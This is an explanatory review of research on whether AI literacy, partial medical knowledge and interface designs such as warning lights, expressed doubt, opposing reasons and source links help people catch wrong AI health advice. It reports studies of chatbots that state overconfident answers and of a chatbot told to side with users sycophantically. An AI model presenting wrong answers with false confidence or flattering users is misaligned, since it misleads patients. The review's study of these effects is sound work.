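There is little evidence that knowing how AI works can substitute for knowing medicine. A software engineer who asks a chatbot about chest pain knows more than most people about how it produces its answer, but no more about chest pain, and may need as much protection from bad advice as other laypeople. Knowledge of AI seems to affect how readily people accept advice, but there are only weak signs that it helps them tell right advice from wrong. Most of the experiments also took place outside medicine.

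### Technical education, AI literacy and frequent use

"Experience with AI" can mean a computer science degree, a high score on an AI literacy questionnaire, or frequent use of ChatGPT. Studies often mix these up, although they can have opposite effects. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether explanations written by a language model helped people understand and trust charts of how an AI system works. The explanations increased trust more among people who often used AI in everyday life than among infrequent users. They appeared to increase trust less among people who had used specialised tools for explaining AI than among those who had not. Combining both kinds of experience into one score might have made these effects cancel out.

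Many AI literacy questionnaires ask people to rate themselves, so a high score may reflect confidence more than knowledge. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own skill with generative AI did not predict how well they managed their use of a language model in a science task or how well they performed on the task.

### Why knowing that AI makes mistakes does not reveal them

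An engineer who knows that language models invent facts has reason to doubt every answer a little, but still can't tell which one is false. Bharos (2022), in *To Err Is AI!*, points out that people find it hard to judge a single piece of AI advice, especially without feedback on how the system has performed. Users often get poor feedback on health advice, since many headaches go away whether or not the advice was right.

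Suppose an engineer knows that a chatbot gets 90 out of 100 health questions right. Each answer then has a 10% chance of being wrong, so checking it is worthwhile whenever a mistake would be more than ten times as bad as the trouble of checking. But the engineer needs medical knowledge to apply this rule. Someone who doesn't know that a sudden, severe headache can mean a bleed around the brain won't realise how much harm a wrong answer could do.

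Technical knowledge provides some clues about whether an individual answer is right. For example, the engineer might look up the references. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, and that 20% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones cite a paper that does not exist. Finding an invented paper raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 10% to 53%, while finding none lowers it only to about 8%. Out of ten wrong answers, the engineer would catch two, and the other eight would look slightly more reliable than they did before the check.

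Omissions are even harder to catch, and they made up most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark. Checking every reference in a reply will not show a user that it should have mentioned a blood test.

Knowledge of AI could also keep people from giving up on a good system too soon. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, cite research in which people who saw an algorithm make a single error became more likely to reject it. They argue that someone who understands why such systems fail can see an error as an expected limitation. This would reduce underreliance, but it is a prediction, and they have not tested their teaching method.

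### Familiarity with AI and willingness to follow it

The largest experiment on AI background tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries identified military aircraft. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed each participant ten images and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each plane belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

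The researchers measured familiarity by asking whether people had heard or read about AI, and knowledge with two quiz questions. Participants counted as experienced if they had done some programming or used an app they believed contained AI. The table gives the statistical model's estimates of how often people changed their answer after an AI recommendation.

| AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
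|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with the least background in AI are averse to it, people with some background show automation bias, and people with the most come closest to relying on it appropriately. They compare the middle group to beginners in other subjects, who learn enough to feel confident before they learn what they don't know.

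The curve alone can't establish this, because a switch counted the same whether the advice was right or wrong. People in the middle may simply have accepted more advice of both kinds. Haritz and colleagues describe a similar hump in research on familiarity and trust, but they interpret it to mean that people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust and that very frequent users may rely too much. The two interpretations would lead to opposite decisions about whom to warn.

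Another result from the aircraft experiment does bear on discernment. Among participants who had done poorly in the practice rounds, Horowitz and Kahn looked at switches that followed the AI's advice and either corrected a mistake or introduced one. About half of these switches were corrections for people with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. The difference reflects better discernment if both groups began with the same number of wrong answers, but a group with more mistakes to correct would also have a higher share.

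Few participants scored near the top of the combined index. The highest score was 0.86, but about three-quarters scored below 0.31, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions completely correctly. The experiment therefore compares people who have barely heard of AI with people who have read about it and perhaps written some code, so it provides little evidence about engineers.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports results separately for correct and incorrect AI advice. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's prediction and chose again. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. The table covers cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first choice.

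| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI experience | 47.1% | 32.3% | 15 points |
| People without | 51.0% | 40.2% | 11 points |

People with AI experience accepted less advice, whether it was right or wrong, and the difference was slightly larger for wrong advice. Some of that extra difference would be expected even if they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They accepted right advice 47% of the time, compared with 51% for others. If they had only been more cautious about all advice, by just enough to explain that difference, they should have accepted wrong advice about 36% of the time. The actual figure was 32%. The remaining 4 points could reflect slightly better judgement, but a gap that small could also be chance.

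### How people with an AI background read explanations

Knowledge of AI might help people find flaws in a system's reasoning, but only if they read it, and participants in Spillner and colleagues' study often didn't. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to test attention, and 87% of the people shown that explanation didn't follow the instruction. AI experience made no detectable difference to how long people took. Experienced people took an estimated 2% longer, with a plausible range from 20% less to 30% more.

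The participants were paid volunteers making predictions about strangers, and someone worried about a lump would presumably read more carefully. The hidden instruction also appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to study the explanation.

People who pay attention can still misread what they see. Ehsan and colleagues asked people with and without a background in AI how they perceived three kinds of explanation of an AI agent's actions: ordinary language that gave reasons, ordinary language without reasons, and raw numbers from the agent's calculations, with no context. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, according to *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which summarises the study.

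People with and without an AI background trusted the numbers for different reasons. Those without one couldn't understand the numbers and took this as a sign that the agent must be intelligent. Those with one associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they couldn't fully make sense of them. Their technical education gave them a reason to trust the format but didn't help them evaluate the content. The study was about perceptions and did not involve health, so it doesn't show how often either group would have followed bad advice. Still, a chatbot that attaches a precise percentage to a diagnosis might well impress users with or without technical training.

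### What short lessons change

The most encouraging evidence comes from teaching people about machine learning. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied how such lessons affect laypeople. According to Haritz and colleagues, the lessons made people more discerning, so that they relied on models that performed well and held back when the output was uncertain or flawed. Haritz and colleagues do not report how large the improvement was.

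The experiment did not involve health chatbots, and the benefit it found may depend on users being able to recognise when a model is likely to fail. For instance, models often do worse on cases unlike those they learned from. A person can learn this in minutes and apply it to a blurred photograph or an obviously odd input. But recognising that a combination of symptoms is unusual takes clinical knowledge, so the same lesson might help a patient much less.

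A tutorial that only shows that AI can be wrong seems to do less. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), such a tutorial made no significant overall difference to people's reliance on an AI or to their performance. It improved reliance among people who had overestimated their own performance but worsened it among those who had underestimated themselves. These subgroup results are tentative because only 87 of the people who took the tutorial had misjudged themselves. They suggest that a single warning may have little average effect because it can improve some people's reliance while worsening that of others.

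*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* found that an AI literacy workshop changed how students worked with a language model but hardly changed how they rated their own abilities. Practice in questioning answers may therefore be more useful than facts about AI, and a self-rating questionnaire after a course could miss the benefit. The task was in science, where students can use what they have studied to reason about an answer. Patients often lack such knowledge, and the Lahore physicians, who had it, still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training.

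### Whether AI-literate users know how well they are doing

People who understand AI might at least know when their answers are doubtful and seek a second opinion. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested this with logic problems from the American law school admission test. In the first of two studies, 246 people solved 20 problems with ChatGPT-4o, rated their confidence in each answer and then estimated their total score. They also rated their own AI literacy.

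Participants averaged 13.0 right answers but thought they had 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and a large earlier sample without AI had averaged 9.5. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly did no better on the test but overestimated their scores more (correlation 0.21). The correlation was 0.20 in a second study, in which the researchers promised 245 AI users a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

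Self-rated technical understanding was only weakly related to overestimation, accounting for about 4% of the variation. A person one standard deviation above average in understanding would have overestimated by less than one question out of 20 more than someone with average understanding.

In the second study, people who rated their technical understanding highly also tended to be worse at judging which of their individual answers were right, a skill more relevant to a patient deciding whether to trust a particular reply. Participants were more confident in a right answer than in one of their own wrong answers about 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The correlation between self-rated technical understanding and this measure was −0.21. In the first study it was only −0.10, which could be due to chance.

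People who describe themselves as technically knowledgeable about AI are no better at judging their AI-assisted work, and perhaps slightly worse. This doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse judges, because the literacy scores were self-ratings, and people who overestimate their knowledge of AI may also overestimate their test scores. Participants also rated their literacy after the problems, so feeling that they had done well with ChatGPT could have raised their ratings. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, attributes the problem to the kind of knowledge involved. In HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from a Finnish research institute, Welsch says AI literacy can be very technical and is "not really helping people" interact fruitfully with these systems.

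The second study does not fully support the headline of that news item. People who worked without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 questions, and people who worked with it by 3.8, so ChatGPT may not have caused their overconfidence.

### AI literacy and trust in medical advice

Some research does concern health, but it measures trust, which is a poor guide to how well people tell good advice from bad. Yao, Zhou and colleagues surveyed people about medical AI for *Trust transfer from medical AI to doctors and hospitals* (*BMC Medical Ethics*, 2025). According to Haritz and colleagues, digital literacy increased trust in medical AI, while AI literacy reduced it. People comfortable with technology may see a medical chatbot as another useful tool, while people who know about AI may think first of its risks.

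Yao and colleagues call the second attitude informed scepticism. Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the AI too much, or if trust falls mainly where the advice is bad. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so it could be that people who already distrust AI read more about its failures, rather than that reading about them lowers trust.

The finding is in tension with much of the writing on AI in healthcare, which recommends literacy as a way to increase trust. The review *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* suggests that health care providers may gain public trust by promoting literacy. In another review, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, 32 articles named users' literacy as a factor in patients' or doctors' trust, and 20 discussed the need for enough trust to get AI adopted. A course that helps a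 hospital get patients to accept its chatbot may not help those patients spot the chatbot's mistakes.

None of these experiments tested engineers and other laypeople on the same mix of correct and incorrect medical advice, so any conclusion about engineers is an inference. The aircraft and dropout experiments suggest that engineers would accept somewhat less advice overall and might be slightly more selective. They would probably be better than other laypeople at catching invented references, but there is no good reason to expect them to notice a plausible wrong dose. Even within medicine, Yu and colleagues found that familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists benefited from using one.

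### Whether partial medical knowledge helps

Many people fall between layperson and clinician because they have lived with a disease for years, cared for a parent or taken a biology degree. Researchers often describe this middle ground in terms of health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* argues that users who understand a medical AI's functions, assumptions and shortcomings can calibrate their trust in it, avoiding both blind deference and outright dismissal. This is a reasonable argument about understanding the system, but the paper does not test it in an experiment, and users who understand a system's shortcomings may still lack medical knowledge.

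Partial medical knowledge should help when it covers the AI's mistake. Someone who knows the usual maximum dose of paracetamol will reject advice to take twice as much. The same person may accept advice to give that maximum to a relative with severe liver disease, for whom it can be too high. Here their knowledge makes the wrong advice more convincing, because the number matches what they learned.

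Something similar may have happened in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, where a wrong explanation cited a feature from the checklist that laypeople had just studied. But every lay participant had studied the checklist, so nobody knows whether people without it would have been misled more or less often.

The few available results suggest that people can become more confident without judging more accurately. In the same experiment, laypeople who had experience of skin disease were more confident than others but no more accurate. The man who poisoned himself with bromide had studied nutrition. However, having had a disease is a loose measure of medical knowledge, and a single patient is weak evidence.

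Doctors working outside their specialty are a better test of how much partial knowledge helps. In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray study, the internal and emergency medicine doctors had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but far less than the radiologists. A patient with a biology degree would presumably do worse than those doctors on an X-ray. But the same patient might do quite well on an everyday question about a disease they have managed for 20 years, so a single health literacy score may poorly predict who needs protection.

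## Design choices that change how much users rely on AI

Patients can't learn medicine before each question, but developers can change how an assistant presents its answers. They can add warnings or confidence ratings, include reasons against the advice, link to sources, or ask for the user's opinion first. Any of these changes could reduce overreliance just by making users doubt everything, so a good experiment has to measure how users respond to both right and wrong advice, which many of the experiments don't do.

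### Warning lights on individual recommendations

After physicians followed planted errors in their first trial, the Lahore researchers tested a remedy in a second, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A randomly chosen group also saw two warning cues when they opened the recommendations.

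One cue was a note giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, meant to set realistic expectations. The other was a numerical rating and a traffic light for the individual case. According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above the benchmark but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the benchmark accuracy was 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% would average about 82% and give a red light, while three ratings of 95% would give an orange one.

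Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9 points). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores rose by about 15 points on each. In the earlier trial, planted errors seem to have lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points per flawed case, so the cues may have reversed about half of that drop. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians.

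The published result combines flawed and sound cases, so it doesn't show whether the cues raised underreliance. Red and orange lights may have led physicians to reject some good recommendations, and a larger gain on the flawed cases would have hidden that loss. The trial also can't separate the effect of the note from that of the light. The note was the same in every case, so it couldn't help physicians tell a flawed recommendation from a sound one. It might have misled them, since a high benchmark score suggests that errors are rare, and half of these recommendations contained one. The light therefore probably accounted for most of the effect, but only a trial that tested each cue alone could confirm this.

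A traffic light helps only if the models behind it detect the error. The researchers inserted the errors, so the three models were checking mistakes that none of them had made. In ordinary use they would be checking ChatGPT's own mistakes, and one of the three ratings came from GPT-5.1, the model that gave the advice. Claude and Gemini were trained on much the same kind of text and may make the same mistakes. If all three models share an error, the physician sees an orange or green light beside a wrong recommendation and may check it less carefully than with no light. The benefit could therefore be smaller in a clinic than in the trial.

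### General disclaimers

Most chatbots display a fixed line such as "AI can make mistakes". The line appears whether an answer is right or wrong, so users can't tell from it which answers to doubt. It can help only by prompting people to check, and people who have seen it hundreds of times may no longer notice it.

In *The Transparency Trap*, a small exploratory study, Todkar (2026) tested different ways of displaying a disclaimer. The 52 participants, most of them highly educated, rated short texts about finance, medicine or AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. On a 5-point scale, participants rated the disclaimer's influence on their opinion at 3.23 for small print, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, differences that could easily be due to chance.

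Participants also gave an average influence rating of 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. They could not have been influenced by a disclaimer they had not seen, so the question was a poor measure of influence. Participants trusted the medical texts most (4.15 out of 5), although the disclaimers on those texts said only that the information was not medical advice. In written comments, some participants took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. A few comments can't show how common this reaction is, but they suggest how a warning could backfire.

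Larger experiments suggest more explicit warnings lower trust without necessarily changing what people decide. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A banner reminding users that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" slightly reduced trust and made the chatbot seem less objective. But people who saw this warning were about as convinced they were in the right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to make amends.

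The researchers could not rule out a small effect on people's conviction, up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Nobody in the experiment asked about health, but a patient who hopes a lump is harmless may welcome agreement just as much, and the warning would then have to counter an answer the patient wants to believe.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* tested warnings on 500 participants, who saw either a generic disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. Some cards covered the risks in general and others covered them for health questions, with or without an explanation of why they arise. Each card stayed on screen for at least five seconds, and participants had to rate its importance. Everyone then read the same five sample conversations with a chatbot, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

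The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the generic disclaimer, so about 62% of the time, someone who saw only the disclaimer would report more trust than someone who saw the cards. Cards about health lowered trust further. On average, participants who saw the cards were no more confident that they could decide when to rely on AI, though those who knew more about AI gained confidence and those who disliked analytical thinking lost some.

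Participants with less knowledge of AI started out more trusting, and their trust fell the most. This drop could be a useful correction, but participants did not have to accept or reject any advice, so the study can't rule out that they became wary of right answers as well as wrong ones. They also had to read the cards, which few users of a real chatbot would do unprompted.

### Answers that state their own uncertainty

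A chatbot can instead express doubt about a particular answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", while for others the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". Everyone could also search the internet.

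Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers' accuracy figures show how often people agreed with the AI's advice when it was right and when it was wrong. The last row shows how often people who never saw the AI's advice gave the same answers.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no expressed doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
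| "I'm not sure, but" on half | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 |
| "It's not clear, but" on half | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, overreliance fell by about 15 points without a rise in underreliance, as a good remedy should achieve. Overall accuracy rose significantly, from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal phrases had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The separate results for wrong advice (overreliance) and right advice (underreliance) come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the rise in overall accuracy.

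The researchers added the expressions of doubt at random, so doubt was unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. The phrases seem to have helped by making people check. Participants in the first-person group searched the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that did not. The benefit therefore depended on having another source and time to consult it. People without AI, who searched for nearly every question, did slightly better still, at 74.2%.

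Expressing doubt makes people less accurate when the AI's answer is right. Within the impersonal group, people were right 11.7 percentage points less often when a correct AI answer expressed doubt, and 15.2 points more often when an incorrect one did. If every error matters equally, adding the impersonal phrase improves accuracy overall only for answers with less than about a 57% chance of being right. For the first-person phrases, the threshold is roughly 70%. These estimates are imprecise, but they show why a chatbot that is right nine times in ten should not express doubt about everything. Doing so would also put people off, since participants who saw first-person doubt were less willing to use the system.

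A newer study, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), tested more detailed ways of showing the AI's uncertainty. It recruited 192 graduates with no medical occupation and gave them eight medical questions, again with half of the AI's answers wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

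None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups. Participants who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information (73% compared with 67%). The gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong answers was about the same in both groups, so the shading apparently made participants defer to the AI more without helping them tell when it was right.

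The diagram led people to check the AI's answers less. Participants who saw it clicked on the AI's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and made fewer web searches. Some may have felt that the diagram was a substitute for checking the answers themselves.

Participants in this study may have had less to gain from uncertainty displays than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Even without a display, they followed about half of the wrong answers, compared with two-thirds in the earlier study. Many said they already knew AI makes mistakes. The displays also relied on the model's own estimates of its uncertainty, which can be low even when the answer is wrong.

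### When the stated confidence is wrong

Confidence ratings help only if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that language models of the time rarely expressed doubt unless prompted to. When they were prompted to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Those models are out of date, but the risk remains for any system that presents false answers confidently.

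People don't seem to notice when an AI's stated confidence is too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to guess which city a photograph showed, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only about a quarter of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. The researchers' measure of following wrong advice was 28% with accurate confidence and 41% with overconfidence. The AI improved people's accuracy by 12 points when its confidence was accurate, but only by about 7 points when it was too high or too low.

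In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI's stated confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and let them practise with feedback. About three-quarters now recognised when it was too high or too low. People followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its right advice, so their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Telling users that a chatbot overstates its confidence may therefore replace one kind of error with the other.

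In a much larger experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) showed 5,151 American AI users one chatbot conversation each, about gardening, physics or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day, five times the correct one. Most participants also saw an indication of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

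People rated the accuracy of answers on a 5-point scale. Answers marked as high-confidence scored 0.15 points higher than those marked as low-confidence, and right answers scored about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones. The markings therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, though both effects were small. People were more sceptical of medical answers overall, but the markings had a similar effect on all three topics. The experiment measured only opinions, so it doesn't show whether people would have acted on the wrong answers.

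People also disagree about what "confident" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to check it again. For that user, even an accurate score of 85% could cause overreliance. Still, in a survey of 1,000 people who used AI at least monthly, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice.

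### Reasons for and against the advice

Explanations usually support the AI's answer, and in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment they made laypeople more likely to follow wrong diagnoses. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether explanations would work better if they were matched to the user's level of trust. The assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was low, and one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was high.

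Laypeople and doctors took part in separate experiments. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among possible diagnoses for a patient. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered first, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI gave reasons for its answer when the trust rating was below 5 and reasons against it when the rating was above 8.

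When the AI gave no explanations, the doctors' trust in it on one problem was correlated with their behaviour on the next. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When it disagreed and was right, they did not switch 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Trust therefore acted partly as a bias, because doctors carried it over from earlier cases to a case where it might not apply.

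When users' trust was high, showing them reasons against the AI's advice reduced overreliance among both doctors and laypeople by 10% to 23%, depending on the experiment. Combined over- and underreliance also fell, so people were not just rejecting more advice. When trust was low, showing reasons for the advice reduced underreliance in both groups by 13% to 31%. Laypeople working with an overconfident AI improved the most. In a further test, with 30 laypeople in each group and a real language model, explanations that adapted to users' trust reduced overreliance at high trust from 56% to 42% and underreliance at low trust from 65% to 44%.

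Giving the same kind of explanation every time worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting reasons became less accurate, which is worrying because most assistants explain their answers this way. Laypeople who always saw opposing reasons from the overconfident AI also did worse when their trust was high than those who never saw any. People may stop weighing an argument that appears every time.

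The doctors' results come from only 20 people per group, and the doctors were choosing from a short list. Comparing moments of low or high trust is also a problem because the explanations could have changed people's trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may have come from different people or harder problems than those in another. The improvement in accuracy across all problems is less open to this objection. It was largest, for both doctors and laypeople, when the AI gave supporting reasons at low trust and opposing reasons at high trust.

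The laypeople were graduates who answered 67% of the questions correctly without help, so they could often judge whether a reason made sense. A patient who reads that a rash might instead be an early sign of Lyme disease may be unable to compare the two possibilities. The opposing reason could still be useful if it led the patient to see a doctor, but the experiment didn't include that option.

A health chatbot would also need an estimate of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of earlier answers by users and the AI. Their best estimate correlated only moderately with reported trust (0.51), and none of their methods reliably detected when trust was very low or very high. A chatbot could ask users directly, but their trust would rest on weaker evidence than in the experiment, because patients rarely learn immediately whether an answer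 was right.

### Links to sources

Links let users compare a chatbot's answer with something a doctor or health service has written, but many users don't click them. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people given AI answers clicked on at least one link for only 31% to 35% of the questions. Yet for 64% to 72% of the questions, they said they had based their final answer on their own reading of the linked sources. Some may have read only the titles, and one participant wrote that a title agreeing with the AI was enough to assume the AI was right.

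Links can make an answer look well researched even to people who don't open them. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that links made it seem as if the chatbot had done research. In their large experiment, people initially trusted answers with source icons more than answers with a confidence percentage, although the icons appeared with both right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues also describe a later study by Kim and others in which sources made people more confident in their answers. Those who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, but still followed some wrong advice.

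How an AI presents its sources can make its claims easier to check. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred to see the exact supporting passage next to each claim, because it spared them from searching a whole page. This should help a careful layperson catch an invented reference or a misquoted dose by comparing two pieces of text. It helps less when the passage is genuine but doesn't apply to the patient. For example, a patient may check the usual dose of a drug against a leaflet without realising that kidney disease changes the dose they need.

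Liao and Sundar found that even a simple check can work if people have to do it, but only half of the participants who had a choice used it. A compulsory check on every answer would probably annoy people, so developers might require it only where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as in answers about drug doses.

### Asking for the user's judgement first

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* notes that the effects of this and other cognitive forcing functions vary across tasks and users. In the best direct comparison in medicine, by Xu and colleagues, the benefit of judging first was not statistically significant after adjustment. Everyone in *Adjust for Trust* answered first, so the experiment can't show whether this helped. But both laypeople and doctors still followed wrong advice, so judging first is not enough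 to prevent overreliance.

The benefit of having users decide before they see the AI's advice depends on how good their first judgement is. A dermatologist who has written down a diagnosis has good grounds for questioning a different one, but a layperson may have only a guess, and committing to it could make them reject correct advice. This might help explain why the laypeople in Kopka and colleagues' German trial, who all chose first, gained nothing from ChatGPT's advice, but the trial had no group that saw the advice first.

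Developers would also have to keep the user's answer out of the model's input, because the model might otherwise repeat it, as the AI often did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. An app could store that answer and show it beside the model's only after the model has finished.

A forced pause requires less effort from users. When laypeople's trust in the AI was high, Srinivasan and Thomason made them wait ten seconds before responding to its advice, which reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, they instead showed a ten-second message saying the AI was thinking before its answer appeared, which did little to reduce underreliance. The first delay seems to have helped because it gave people time to think about advice they had already seen. The researchers did not test either delay on doctors. A pause also can't supply missing knowledge, so it may help more with science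 questions that people can reason through than with questions about an unfamiliar drug.

### Which remedies work without medical knowledge

Some of these remedies help users reason about the advice, and others tell them what to do without any reasoning about medicine.

| Remedy | What the user has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Warning light or confidence rating | Act on the signal, for example by asking a professional |
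| General disclaimer | Work out which answers to doubt |
| Expressed doubt about one answer | Look elsewhere and understand what they find |
| Reasons for and against | Judge which reasons are stronger |
| Source links | Find the relevant passage and tell whether it applies to them |
| Judging first | Form an opinion worth comparing with the AI's |
| Forced pause | Use the extra time to think of an objection |

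Warning lights are the most promising remedy for people with no medical knowledge, because a layperson can respond to a red light without knowing why it is red. However, the Lahore researchers tested theirs only on physicians. Having the AI express doubt is the next most promising, because users who doubt an answer can look for a reliable web page, which takes less expertise than judging an argument about a diagnosis. Most of the other remedies work best for people who can already recognise faulty reasoning.

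How well a light protects laypeople would depend almost entirely on its accuracy. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 out of 100 questions right, and the light turns red for seven of the ten wrong answers and nine of the right ones. Someone who asks a pharmacist about every red answer and accepts the rest would accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones without checking them. The gap between those rates, their discernment, would be 60 points, even with no medical knowledge. If the models behind the light share most of the chatbot's mistakes and catch only two of the ten, the same person would accept 80% of the wrong answers, and discernment would fall to 10 points.

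A physician might still catch some of those eight unflagged errors, but a layperson following the light would accept all eight. Even with an accurate light, users need someone to ask. In the first case, the user would have to consult a pharmacist for 16 of the 100 questions, which is hard for people who turned to a chatbot because they had no doctor or could not afford one.

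## Which assistants are safe for which users

The skin experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests giving clinicians fuller AI advice than the public. The clinicians' assistant might name a likely diagnosis and a dose, while the public's would describe possibilities and recommend seeing a doctor. In Zewe's article, Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Restricting the public's version might also save doctors work. Columbia DBMI points out that when a patient already believes a wrong AI diagnosis, the doctor has to find the real problem and talk the patient out of the false one.

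The policy assumes that clinicians catch the AI's errors and have time to look for them. It also assumes that laypeople can't catch errors and are better off with no advice than with advice that is sometimes wrong. The evidence partly supports the assumptions about who can catch errors. Whether laypeople do better without the advice depends on what they would do instead.

### Whether clinicians catch errors and have time to check

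Clinicians catch errors best in tasks they do often, but even the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment missed many. The Lahore physicians followed errors planted in the AI's advice even though they had time to check it. If an assistant were open to all clinicians, many would ask it about subjects outside their field, where they may need nearly as much protection as the public.

Fuller advice isn't always more useful to clinicians, either, and LLM explanations may have reduced the benefit of AI for the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study. According to Zewe, it might work better if users gave their own hypothesis first and the AI then pointed out other conditions to consider. Zewe also reports that the AI did better than people when a disease looked subtle, but people did much better when an image showed atypical symptoms or unrelated features. Clinicians lose that advantage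 if they stop thinking after reading the AI's answer.

Checking also takes time, even when there is little to correct. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They rated the drafts 4.86 on a 10-point scale where 5 meant their own usual standard, and changed only about 8% of the content. They still saved no time because they had to verify everything, which the researchers call an accountability paradox.

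*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real clinics, nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients needed editing and the time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and sometimes added editing work. If checking a draft thoroughly takes about as long as writing a reply, a busy clinician can save time mainly by checking less.

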